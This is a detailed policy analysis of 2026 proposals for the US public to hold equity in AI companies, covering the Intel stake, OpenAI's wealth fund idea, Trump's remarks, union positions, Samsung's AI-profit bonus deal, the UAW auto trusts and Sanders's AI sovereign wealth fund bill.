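Intel's shares closed at a record $140.94 on June 22, 2026, which made the government's 433.3 million shares worth about $61 billion. By November 6, the price had fallen to $56.28 and the value of the stake to about $24 billion, according to Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*. Much of the fall came on October 30, when the shares dropped 29% after Intel published its outlook for the next quarter. Other shareholders then sued, accusing the company of hiding the effects of a prolonged slowdown in personal computers, according to Claims Journal's *Intel Sued By Shareholders Following 29% Stock Plunge* (2026).

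Intel shares traded at $59.68 on December 2 (Moadel, 2026, *Intel Is Down 58% From Its 52-Week High*). At that price, the government's stake is worth about $25.9 billion, $17 billion more than the grants that paid for it. The $25.9 billion includes all the shares placed in escrow, and the shares the government received outright at closing would be worth about $16.4 billion.

Trump claimed a much larger gain, telling CNBC on July 2, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months." Even at the record close, the gain on Intel was about $52 billion.

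The public had received none of that gain as cash when Trump spoke. Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, and the agreement barred the government from selling for the first year, until late August 2026. The government therefore could not have sold at the June peak. Since the ban ended, it has been able to sell only through large public offerings run by groups of banks. A stake like this would be a poor source of income for a fund that was supposed to pay households every year, even if the shares rose in value.

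### OpenAI's public wealth fund

OpenAI published a version of Altman's idea on April 6, 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026), as one of several proposals in a paper about preparing for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at all kinds of tasks. On the web page for *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invited others to change them.

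The paper left open who would pay into the fund, and its passage on the fund did not commit OpenAI to giving anything. OpenAI wrote that policymakers and AI companies should "work together to determine how to best seed the Fund." That wording could cover donated shares, a tax on AI companies or ordinary public money. Semafor later described the proposal as a fund of donated equity, which matches what Altman had reportedly offered in private.

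OpenAI was clearer about who would benefit. The fund would give "every citizen" a stake in the growth that AI produces, including people who own no stocks, and its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens." A surgeon and a laid-off call center worker would presumably receive the same amount. The AFL-CIO's convention wanted guarantees for people who lose work to AI, and an equal payment to everyone is a weak form of guarantee. The payments would also leave out workers who are not citizens.

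The fund would invest in AI developers and in the wider group of companies that use AI, which would make it less exposed to swings like those in the Intel stake. If AI developers made up a tenth of the fund and their shares fell by half, that drop would reduce the fund's value by 5%. But a fund that began with donated OpenAI shares would have all its money in one company, and it could spread the risk only by selling some of those shares.

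The economic argument for such a fund is that AI may weaken the link between growth and wages. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that if machines produce more of the value and labor less, wealth will go mostly to those who "own the robots," so more people should be owners. But Eryk Salvaggio's *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (2026) treats OpenAI's paper as marketing from a company under pressure from competitors and from its upcoming public offering.

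### What Trump said in June

NOTUS reported late on June 4, 2026, that senior officials had held preliminary talks with major AI companies about acquiring some of their shares. The companies would give up the shares voluntarily, and the returns might pay for a dividend to all American households. NOTUS's sources cautioned that the details were changing, that the legal mechanism was unclear, and that there might be no deal. Sanders had proposed a compulsory 50% stake earlier that week.

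Trump confirmed the idea the next day aboard Air Force One. "Pieces could be given to the American public," he told reporters, making the public "a partner with the companies." He said of the companies, "I have spoken to all of them" (Fortune, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026) reported that he also expected to meet "all the big" AI developers at the White House the following week.

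Four people told the Washington Examiner (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, 2026) that some of those companies had not been part of any such conversations, and people in the industry and at the White House said that no meeting was scheduled. One source called Trump's account "largely an overexaggeration" and guessed that he had talked to one person. Several thought that person was Altman. These sources were anonymous, and some may have worked for OpenAI's competitors, but *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) also cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had been caught off guard. A person familiar with Anthropic's dealings with the government told the Examiner that the company had not discussed equity with the administration.

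OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI declined to comment to the Examiner, though an OpenAI spokeswoman had referred NOTUS to the April paper. Another industry source rejected the idea, saying "we don't endorse the business model."

On June 10, Trump described the meeting as still to come, telling reporters in the Oval Office that he would see "the top 12 or 15 executives very shortly" and that they were discussing "giving back something to the public." Erickson and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump says he thinks AI companies will agree to 'giving back'*, took this as an apparent reference to government stakes, though his words could also describe a cash payment. He predicted that the companies would agree and that the public would become "very rich."

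In these remarks he did not say how large the stakes would be, whether the shares would carry votes, or which companies besides "the big" ones would take part. He also did not say whether the money would go to households, individual citizens or the Treasury. Nolan reported that some industry sources expected stakes of 1% to 5%. She also quoted Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, who thought the administration would probably need Congress's permission to hold the shares, unless it used an existing or new government-affiliated body.

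Nobody could check the promise of riches without knowing the size of the stake. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* calculated, for example, that 2% of a company worth $3 trillion would be $60 billion. If the government sold the whole stake at that price and divided the money among about 340 million Americans, each would get a one-time payment of roughly $176. If a fund instead kept the shares and managed to pay out 4% of their value each year, each person would get about $7 a year. Even if a dozen companies of that size each gave 2%, the one-time payment would be about $2,100 per person, which most households would welcome but which would not make anyone very rich.

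### Stated motives and suspected ones

Altman said he wanted to spread the economic benefits of AI more widely, according to NOTUS's sources. Other people in the industry suspected that OpenAI wanted protection. "It's hard to fail when the government is attached to you," one told the Examiner. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion in 2026, according to a report cited by Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. Lichtenberg used the phrase "a bailout in a blazer" to describe a stake in companies losing that much.

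That description fits a purchase better than a gift, because donated shares would bring OpenAI no cash, whereas Intel received billions of dollars in its deal. The more plausible worry is that a government that owned part of OpenAI, and had promised households a dividend from it, would later find it harder to let the company fail.

Nolan suggested a simpler motive. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and giving away a small part of the company beforehand could win a lot of political goodwill at low cost. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, said that AI executives reeked of "desperation" and that the government should take 50%. None of this proves that Altman's stated reason was false, since a company can want both to share its wealth and to be harder to regulate or abandon.

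Trump was unusually open about his political reason, saying that if Americans benefited from AI, "they're going to like it better." Axios thought he was mainly interested in profit, and he encouraged that view by saying, with Intel in mind, that he "should be a stockbroker." A former White House aide told the Examiner that Trump's talk of a meeting was an "opening move" to get the companies to negotiate. The aide said executives had to "play ball or he can just turn off the money." What happened at Intel is a reason to doubt that any donation would be fully voluntary.

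Several Republicans disliked the idea regardless of the motive. Senator Ted Cruz said the federal government should not be "an equity holder in private companies," and Senator Josh Hawley feared a combination of "big bureaucrats" and a "Big Tech monopolist" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had attacked Sanders's plan as nationalization hours before Trump spoke on June 5. Axios attributed Sacks's opposition to libertarian views and concern about what Democrats might do with the shares once in power.

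Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, raised the objection most relevant to the unions' program. She told NOTUS that the government would be both a shareholder and a regulator, and might avoid making or enforcing safety rules that reduced the value of its own investment. If a new rule cut the value of Axios's $3 trillion company by a tenth, the government's 2% stake would lose $6 billion. That is less than a thousandth of yearly federal spending, so the money alone should not stop a determined regulator. But the loss might matter much more to a president who treats the share price as proof of his own skill.

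## June 11, 2026: what Shuler said about government stakes

Trump was still promising to meet AI executives when Mueller interviewed Shuler at the end of the convention. They talked mostly about how the federation would campaign on AI, and Shuler discussed government stakes in two of her answers. Mueller said Trump had that day repeated his idea of AI companies giving equity to the federal government to provide returns to the public, and asked Shuler whether it was a good one.

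The interviewer asked about Trump's version of the proposal. Semafor's introduction described the proposal as "floated on the left and right," but neither Shuler nor the interviewer mentioned Sanders in the published transcript. Shuler had no obvious wish to avoid him. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reported that she joined him and other union leaders in April at a press conference against "AI oligarchs."

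Shuler answered that Trump had put forward such "schemes" in other industries, that they "seem to never manifest," and that they certainly did not benefit working people. She called the federation's plan "more responsible" and said Trump had no interest in protections that would stop companies from "running away with the profits." Mueller then suggested that the way the returns were created mattered, not the returns themselves. "Yeah," Shuler said, adding that the federation had taken no position when Trump tried this "in a couple different industries." She said ceding equity was not "necessarily" the federation's vision of how the economy could work better for working people.

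These answers are better described as skeptical than as a rejection. When Mueller suggested that Shuler would not support a data center moratorium, she replied only "No." She gave no such reply on equity. She did say "We say no, we put our foot down," but in the transcript, which Semafor edited for length, those words follow a complaint about companies trying to take over society. Her remark about having no position referred to Trump's earlier deals, so it did not strictly cover AI, but the convention had not taken a position on AI stakes either.

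Someone can dislike Trump's deals and still want the government to own shares. In the letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the Intel deal but called equity investments a potentially important tool. She and Sanders had earlier proposed that chipmakers give the government shares, warrants or debt in return for subsidies. Nothing Shuler said rules out a similar view.

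### Trump's record with company shares

Shuler was wrong to suggest that Trump's schemes never materialize. Intel had issued shares to the government nine months earlier, and Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, counted more than two dozen companies with such deals by July. She would have been right about Spirit Airlines, which the administration considered taking over in 2026. The two sides could not agree and the airline closed, according to Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public*. Trump had so far only talked about taking stakes in AI developers.

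Her claim that the deals do not help workers is better supported. When the Biden administration announced Intel's subsidies in March 2024, the Communications Workers of America called for a binding agreement with the company in *To Ensure That CHIPS Act Funding Creates Good Jobs, Intel Must Sign*. Intel's award later that year included promises to work closely with unions and expand affordable childcare, according to Warren's letter. The share deal then gave the public a stake in Intel but lifted some of the workforce requirements attached to the money, according to ChannelNews' *CHIPS Act Requirements for Intel Waived*.

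US Steel is the best counterexample. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, Trump obtained a "golden share," a special share that lets the president veto a broad range of actions affecting the workforce, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations* (2025). That September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, which had about 800 workers. The White House said it prevented this by threatening a veto, according to the Associated Press's *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025). The company reversed its decision but would not discuss the White House's account.

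It is hard to say how many jobs the threat saved, because US Steel had already promised no layoffs or pay cuts at the plant. The protections for Granite City expire in 2027. The United Steelworkers had no control over the veto, and when the deal closed, the union said it still did not know key terms. A different president, or the same one after a change of mind, could let the next plant go idle.

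### Whether ownership and protection conflict

Shuler's complaint that Trump had no interest in protecting workers is more about Trump than about the government owning shares. Congress could create a public fund and, in the same law, require a human to review every dismissal that software recommends. The shares would also outlast Trump's presidency. Her complaint is therefore a good reason to keep his administration from managing the shares, but a weak reason to oppose a fund with independent managers.

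Separating the two is still politically risky, because a president who can offer households a dividend may feel less pressure to offer them rules on surveillance or firing. Shuler did not make this argument, though it would have strengthened her case.

Shuler agreed that how companies create returns matters more than the returns themselves, but the wording was Mueller's, so her agreement should be read with some care. The point is a strong argument against a small stake without votes. Suppose a warehouse worker receives $1,000 a year from a public fund while software at work counts her bathroom breaks. The money may help with the rent, but it gives her no more say over the software.

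A stake with voting rights could affect both. Sanders's bill, for instance, would use voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public. Wilkins and Tucker argue that the real issue is whether the public gets a meaningful say in how AI companies change the workplace, and they see public equity as a way to get it. They say public ownership has limited the offshoring of jobs at firms such as Volkswagen.

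But voting shares in an AI developer would not give the government control over other employers. If it owned half of OpenAI, it could stop the company from selling a product that scores employees' tone of voice, but those shares would not let it stop a warehouse from buying a similar product elsewhere or punishing people for bathroom breaks. Workers would need a law or a union contract to prevent that, so Shuler's preference makes sense on this point even if the public stake is large.

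### How the federation would share the gains

The convention had not said how workers should share in AI's gains, but its other demands suggest that the federation prefers to rely first on bargaining, backed by taxes and a stronger safety net. Resolution 7 mentions sharing gains directly after demanding that employers bargain over AI, and its AI text later calls unions the best way for workers to get through the change.

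The AFL-CIO also wants labor conditions on public money. Its resolution proposes terms that are nearly the reverse of the Intel deal's. A manufacturer that takes a subsidy would have to recognize its workers' right to unionize, meet local wage standards and employ union apprentices. Data center owners would pay their "fair share" of taxes, and states could reclaim tax breaks from owners that broke the attached conditions.

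Elsewhere in the convention's program, delegates opposed any privatization of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company with tens of thousands of union employees. They also wanted to use pension capital for worker-friendly investments, according to North Shore AFL-CIO. The federation evidently has no general objection to public ownership or to investing workers' money in shares, but it lacks a reason to expect that a government stake in an AI company would bring union jobs or contracts.

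The AFL-CIO also has an institutional interest in bargaining, because a raise won in a contract gives workers a reason to join a union and a check from a public fund does not. Shuler's reasons may still be right, but bargaining cannot help everyone. A freelance illustrator who loses her clients to AI has no employer to bargain with, so she would need one of the federation's other remedies or a dividend.

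### Samsung: workers bargain for AI profits

Mueller ended by asking whether more workers would prepare to walk out, after tens of thousands at Samsung had threatened to strike "over AI." Shuler said that US unions were watching their counterparts overseas and were increasingly alarmed themselves, but she did not predict strikes. She accepted the misleading description of the dispute. Samsung's workers wanted a larger share of the profits from selling memory chips for AI computers, and were not trying to stop AI from managing or replacing them.

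Their unions demanded that Samsung remove a cap that limited bonuses to 50% of annual pay, put 15% of its operating profit into bonuses, and keep the new system beyond 2026, according to Liu and Seo in *AI turned Samsung into a $1 trillion company*. Workers at the rival chipmaker SK Hynix already had a deal for 10% of operating profit, and their average bonus had reached about $465,000. More than 48,000 Samsung employees were ready to strike for 18 days during a worldwide shortage of memory chips.

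Hours before the strike was due to begin in May 2026, Samsung offered workers 10.5% of its chip division's profit. Almost 74% of the union members who voted accepted. *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the deal covers about 78,000 employees, who could each receive roughly $370,000 for the year and an average raise of 6.2%. The bonus system is to last ten years, but SamMobile (2026) reported that payments depend on the division meeting business targets.

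Financial News (2026) reported that Samsung kept the 50% cap on its regular bonus. The new bonus is paid on top of that. The whole chip division shares 40% of the pool, and the other 60% is divided by business unit, so people in the profitable memory business get more.

Samsung will pay the new bonus in its own shares. In October, *삼성전자 반도체 특별성과급, 내년 주총 후 지급…3월 말~4월 초* (박 and 권, 2026) reported that employees would receive the shares in March or April 2027, after the annual shareholders' meeting, and could not sell them immediately. Bargaining and ownership were alternatives in the Semafor interview, but Samsung's workers got shares through bargaining.

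The gains went to the workers with the most power to stop production. Samsung's chip workers received bonuses about 100 times those of colleagues who make phones and other devices, according to South China Morning Post's *US$402,000 bonus splits Samsung device and chip workers as anger, feud mount* (2026). A smaller union asked a court to block the agreement. Samsung's largest union reportedly lost so many members that it no longer represented a majority of employees (Fan, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*, 2026).

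AI in the workplace became a more direct issue in later disputes. By July, unions at other South Korean companies, including carmakers, were demanding both profit shares and job protections against AI, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). A public fund would help a Samsung chip worker less than this deal did, but it would do far more for someone who has no employer or whose employer makes no money from AI.

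### The auto trusts: shares without control

American unions had their own experience with company shares, though neither Mueller nor Shuler mentioned it. When GM and Chrysler went bankrupt in 2009, a trust that paid for the health care of retired United Auto Workers (UAW) members received shares in both companies in place of money the companies owed. KFF Health News' *Chrysler Deal Could Jeopardize Retiree Health Benefits if Restructured Company Does Not* quoted a comparison with a debtor who cannot pay and offers the creditor stock to sell.

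GM had owed $20 billion toward retirees' health care. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Obama Administration Auto Restructuring Initiative General Motors Restructuring* (2009), the trust would instead get 17.5% of the new company's ordinary shares, warrants to buy another 2.5%, a $2.5 billion note, and $6.5 billion of preferred shares that paid a fixed 9%, or $585 million, a year.

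The trust could choose one GM director, with the UAW's consent, but could not vote its shares. GM closed 11 facilities and idled 3 more under the same restructuring plan. The union secured a commitment to build a small car at an idled UAW factory, but as a term of the rescue, not through the trust's role as a shareholder. The government took about 60% of GM and promised to stay out of daily operations.

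At Chrysler the gap between ownership and control was even wider. The trust initially held 676,924 of the company's 1 million ownership units, or about 68%, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2010). (The more familiar figure of 55% allows for units that Fiat could earn later.) Yet the trust chose only one board member. According to the Red Deer Advocate, UAW president Ron Gettelfinger told reporters that the trust had essentially no voting rights because it had to vote with a majority of the independent directors.

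Retirees worried about the value of what they were getting. After the Labor Department asked for comments on the GM transfer, it received more than 200 phone calls and about 100 written messages, according to a second notice in the Federal Register (2010). Some objected that the shares had an uncertain value and no ready market. The trust's main sales and redemptions at GM turned out as follows:

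| Year | What the trust sold or redeemed | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 89 million ordinary shares | $2.9 billion |
| 2013 | 20 million ordinary shares, 120 million preferred shares and its warrants | $4.1 billion |
| Reported January 2015 | Its last 140 million preferred shares | $3.5 billion |
| 2018 | 40 million ordinary shares | $1.6 billion |

These figures come from *Insider Trading History of Uaw Retiree Medical Benefits Trust*, a compilation of securities filings; announcements by the trust's investment manager, including Brock Fiduciary Services' *GM Redeems All Outstanding Series A Preferred Shares Managed by Brock Fiduciary* (2015); and an Associated Press (2013) report on the warrants. They add up to about $12.1 billion. Gardner Business Media reported that the trust had 140 million GM shares before the 2018 sale, which would leave about 100 million afterward, worth about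 $4 billion at the sale price. With the $2.5 billion note, the total is roughly $18.6 billion, excluding dividends and interest. The trust eventually got close to what GM had owed, but parts of it took nine years or more.

The trust's Chrysler shares also gained about $900 million in value in a year. The trust put its remaining 41.5% stake at $3.6 billion at the end of 2012, according to ABI's *Trust Estimated Chrysler Stake Value at 3.6 Billion*. But the trust needed cash for medical bills and was fighting with Fiat, the majority owner, over what the stake was worth.

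The shares did better as an investment than many retirees feared, but they gave autoworkers very little influence because the terms did not provide for any. A government stake in AI companies on similar terms would justify Shuler's doubts about control, though it could still pay for something useful.

### What unions said afterward

Sanders introduced his bill on June 18, a week after the interview. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, named no union supporters. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the AFL-CIO or any affiliate had publicly endorsed or opposed the bill, or taken a formal position on a public stake in AI companies.

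The American Federation of Teachers, an affiliate, came closest. Its resolution *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, adopted on July 18, commits the union to fight for workers to have "ownership, bargaining power and democratic participation" in decisions about technology and the distribution of productivity gains. "Ownership" could mean shares, but the sentence reads more naturally as a demand for a say in those decisions. The resolution does not mention Sanders's bill or a public fund.

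The teachers' union is much clearer about taxes. It wants a substantial "tech tax" on large technology companies, AI profits, large automation systems and data centers to pay for schools, retraining, health care, pensions and other public needs. Such a tax could bring in cash every year without the government selling shares. But the part on profits would raise nothing from an AI developer that was still losing money, even if its shares were making its owners rich.

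## June to December 2026: the stake proposals in detail and what became of them

Bernie Sanders's plan was far more detailed than anything Trump or Altman had proposed. He outlined it on June 1 in a Senate speech and a video, then in a New York Times op-ed, and introduced it as a bill on June 18, a week after Shuler's interview. It would give the public a 50 percent stake in the largest AI companies. The Trump administration had not named a figure when Sanders introduced the bill, and Altman was reportedly discussing 5 percent in July. By early December there was no sign that any AI developer had given the government shares or that the Senate had voted on the bill.

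### The argument from collective knowledge

Sanders argues that the public should own part of these companies because it helped make what they sell. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* opens with findings that make this argument. They state that the public should share in the wealth a public resource generates, as Alaskans do with oil, and that AI is such a resource because its value comes from generations of books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations. According to the findings, a few "oligarchs" have "essentially stolen" this work without asking or paying the people who did it. Munis (2026) reports in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* that Sanders told reporters even tweets and emails are "part of AI."

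One weakness in the comparison with oil is that Norway and Alaska built their funds on resources their governments already owned or controlled, as Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. A novel belongs to its author or publisher. If AI companies stole it, the obvious remedy is to pay the author, as the AFL-CIO's copyright principle would require. Sanders's fund would pay an American novelist the same as everyone else in the country and pay nothing to a Nigerian novelist whose books trained the same model, although the findings credit "humanity" with creating AI's value.

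The argument works better for tweets and emails. Nobody could calculate what one person's messages added to a model, so an equal payment to everyone may be the fairest practical option. But the argument doesn't explain why the public should own half of a company instead of a tenth. The bill also covers chipmakers, and the argument fits them poorly because people's songs weren't used to make processors.

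The findings also overstate the industry's support by listing OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as backers of an AI sovereign wealth fund. OpenAI and Anthropic had both suggested a fund of some kind, but the Musk quotation is about government checks and does not mention shares. Altman asked to meet Sanders in June and told him the public should have equity in AI companies, but that he could not support a 50% stake.

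### How companies would pay the tax

Companies would pay the tax once, in new shares instead of cash. Suppose a company is worth $100,000 and has 1,000 shares. It would issue another 1,000 and give them to the Treasury, which would then own half. The company would still be worth $100,000, but each share would be worth $50 instead of $100, so the existing owners would lose $50,000. The bill overrides any limit that a company's charter places on issuing new shares.

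The bill also includes rules meant to keep companies from shrinking the public's half later. If a company gave its engineers 100 shares as pay, it would have to issue 100 more to the fund. The penalty for underpaying the tax is calculated as if the tax were 60%. A company that moved its legal home abroad would generally still count as American if its old shareholders kept most of the stock, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States.

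A company would owe the tax once its yearly revenue from AI passed $200 million, even if it was losing money. The full tax, half the company's shares, would fall due all at once. A startup with $199 million in AI revenue would owe nothing, but another $2 million in sales that year would make it hand over half its shares, which is a strong reason to put off a sale until January.

In early June, Fortune (2026) described the plan as a way for every American to own a piece of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The finished bill covers many more companies. It applies to those that develop or sell large AI models, run big data centers, make the chips and computers for those centers, or build robots that work partly on their own, which could include a maker of self-driving tractors. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* concluded that the government would own half of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft,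 Nvidia and SpaceX.

Sanders's estimate that the fund would be worth $7 trillion depends on this breadth. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in June, so half of the company would supply about $480 billion, or 7% of the total. Much of the rest would have to come from larger companies that sell chips and computing power.

Companies with both AI and other businesses would first have to split up. The Federal Trade Commission would give them 90 days to separate the two, and the public would take half of the AI part only. The two parts could not share directors, lend to each other or run joint ventures. Axios compared the task to dividing online from offline business in 1998, a distinction that soon became meaningless. For example, when Google answers a search with AI-written text and shows an advertisement beside it, the revenue belongs to both its AI business and its advertising business.

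The separation rule could also undo existing investments, because an AI company may not be "held by" any entity that has other kinds of business. Read literally, this would force Google, which also sells advertising, to give up its roughly 14% of Anthropic. A court might decide that the phrase refers only to outright ownership. Either way, companies would have 90 days to separate their businesses, which usually takes large companies a year or more. The tax would fall due at the deadline even if a company had not finished.

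### Who would control the public's half

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI inside the Treasury would vote the shares. The president would appoint its seven commissioners with the Senate's approval. One seat would go to a representative of labor, and others to people with experience in AI, privacy, public fund management, and public safety or national security. Commissioners could not own AI shares, and for five years after leaving they could not work for an AI company.

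The fund would receive the same mix of shares as the existing owners, including any with extra votes. Founders who control a company through such shares would have to match each one with a share for the public. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority but could not pass one alone. In practice it would usually win, because some shareholders always fail to vote.

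The commission would also put as many of its own people as possible on each company's board. Directors normally have a legal duty to the company and its shareholders, but these directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for it. Sanders said the commissioners could try to stop decisions that could cause widespread job losses, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). For example, the directors they chose could oppose the release of a system designed to replace call center staff.

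Unions would have less influence than the labor seat suggests, because the bill does not require anyone to consult the AFL-CIO about who fills it. The Senate majority leader would draw up a list of candidates after consulting the two senior members of the labor committee, and the president would choose from that list.

### Smaller stakes, and what the administration considered

On July 2, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) summarized a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting that the leading AI companies each give 5%. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) emphasized OpenAI's own shares. If OpenAI gave 5% alone, its investors would bear a cost that Anthropic's would not, whereas a gift from every company would leave their relative positions unchanged. Five percent was the top of the range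 that industry sources had expected in June.

The administration was divided over what to do with any shares it got. Munis, citing Semafor, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the equity into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children. Vice President Vance said that Trump supported giving Americans a stake, and described "pre-distribution" instead of cash payments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Pre-distribution usually means giving people assets at the start, so that they own part of the growth, instead of taxing the winners later and sending everyone else a check. That is closer to Bessent's idea than to a fund that pays dividends.

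The two options would help different people. A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion, for example, would be worth $50 billion. A sovereign wealth fund could hold the whole stake, vote it as a block and pay both adults and children. If the government instead divided the shares equally among the roughly 73 million Americans under 18, each child would get about $685 in an account that generally stays locked until adulthood, while a 50-year-old who lost a job to AI would get nothing.

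Lutnick's option required a sovereign wealth fund. Trump had ordered plans for one in February 2025, without mentioning AI, but DeHaven notes that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one. Trump Accounts already existed, but Congress would probably still have to approve putting donated shares into them.

The proposals also differed on how the government would get the shares. Companies could donate them, as Altman suggested. The government could demand them in return for something, as it did with Intel's grants. Or Congress could require them by law, as Sanders proposed. A donation is hard to tell from a demand when companies depend on the government's goodwill. In June, Semafor reported that AI companies were opposing equity stakes when asked but otherwise keeping quiet, hoping that Trump would lose interest. It also suggested that the administration's export controls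 on Anthropic could become a "stepping stone" toward a stake.

### What the public would receive

The bill sets the yearly payout at 5% of the fund's average value, less the cost of running the fund. Before those costs, 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. The fund could therefore make the $1,000 payments that Sanders's office advertised if the $7 trillion estimate is right.

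The same 5% rate gives much smaller amounts for the other proposals:

| Stake | Value | Per person, if sold once | Per person each year at 5% | The same after share prices halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of one $3 trillion company | $60 billion | $176 | $9 | $4 |
| 5% of one $1 trillion company | $50 billion | $147 | $7 | $4 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $2,059 | $103 | $51 |
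| 50% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $20,588 | $1,029 | $515 |

The companies in Sanders's estimate must be worth about $14 trillion in total, since a 50% stake in them is worth $7 trillion. The figures for a one-time sale of the two largest stakes are only theoretical, because prices would collapse if the government tried to sell trillions of dollars in shares at once.

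A fall in prices would quickly reduce payments to households. The bill averages the fund's value over the months of a single year, so if prices fell by half midway through the year, that year's payment would be about $770 and the next year's about $515. Payments can vary widely even from a fund with far more varied investments. According to the bill's findings, Alaska's dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

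Sanders's office said that if the companies lost value, they "would bear the losses, not the federal government." This is misleading, since the fund would bear half of every loss. Sanders was more accurate when he told reporters, "We're not buying it. We're getting it." The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who had come to rely on the money would still be hurt if they lost it.

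A bigger problem is the source of the cash. Under the bill, no payment can require the fund to sell shares. Axios and Roll Call both read this as a complete ban on selling, which overstates the text, but the rule does leave dividends as the main source. The fund would hold the same kinds of shares as everyone else, so companies that paid the public would have to pay their private owners equally. To send the fund $350 billion a year, they would have to pay out $700 billion, or 5% of their value, which is far more than fast-growing technology companies usually pay.

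Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A 5% dividend on its June valuation would cost about $48 billion a year, six times its annual cash flow at that pace. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies were not making a profit and said, "We will see what happens."

Even with the cash in hand, Congress would have to pass a law to spend it. The bill authorizes spending on direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment, so Congress could put the whole sum into hospitals and send no checks. Some workers might be better off with that than with the $1,000 that the bill's supporters will remember.

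### Objections and replies

DeHaven shares Nat Purser's concern about a government that regulates companies it partly owns, and notes that the government also buys from, taxes and investigates them. With a stake as large as Sanders proposes, voters would have a conflict of interest too. A safety rule that cut the value of AI companies by a tenth would reduce the fund by $700 billion and each person's yearly payment by about $100, and senators who supported the rule would have to defend those losses. If the government held only a 5% stake in one company, the same rule would cost each person less than a dollar a year.

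Sanders's bill follows Wilkins and Tucker's idea of ownership as a way to get a say over AI, and directs the commissioners to promote safety and worker welfare. But it also makes the public's payments depend on dividends. If the commission followed those instructions by slowing down a profitable product to protect jobs, the payments would shrink.

David Sacks called Sanders's plan nationalization. The term fits a law that would take half the votes and half the board seats and let directors put public goals ahead of profit, even though private investors would keep the other half. It would be a poor description of a 5% gift, especially one without votes. Sacks's reported worry about what Democrats might do with the shares was reasonable, since by October progressives were already considering how to use government stakes for their own goals, with 2028 in mind (Mueller, 2026, *Trump turned the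 government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*).

Sanders's bill would create an independent commission to guard against political control. Its members would serve five-year terms and publish their votes every quarter, and they could be dismissed only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. No more than four could belong to the same party. A party that controlled both chambers would still choose all the candidates, because the Senate majority leader would draw up four of the seven lists and the speaker of the House the other three. If Congress had passed the bill in June 2026, Republican leaders would have written the lists and Trump would have chosen from them. The limits on dismissal might also not hold, because the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal since 2020.

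The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, objects that the plan would damage competition. US law generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies, since the companies might stop competing. Under Sanders's bill, directors with the same instructions would sit on the boards of nearly every large AI company. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the directors have the same goals.

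The ban on coordination creates a problem for Sanders's supporters as well. If the commission stopped only OpenAI from selling software that scores employees' tone of voice, employers could buy it from another company. If it stopped Anthropic and Google too, the companies could argue that the commission was coordinating their conduct. A law against the software would avoid both problems.

A compulsory transfer would certainly be challenged in court. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, and the companies would receive nothing. Sanders argues that the transfer is a tax, and taxes do not normally require compensation. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any tax on simply owning property among the states by population, which is probably why the bill calls its tax an "excise tax" on AI activity. A judge could accept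 that label or decide that a tax payable only in voting shares is really a seizure. There is no close precedent for a tax like this on successful companies, so the outcome is hard to predict.

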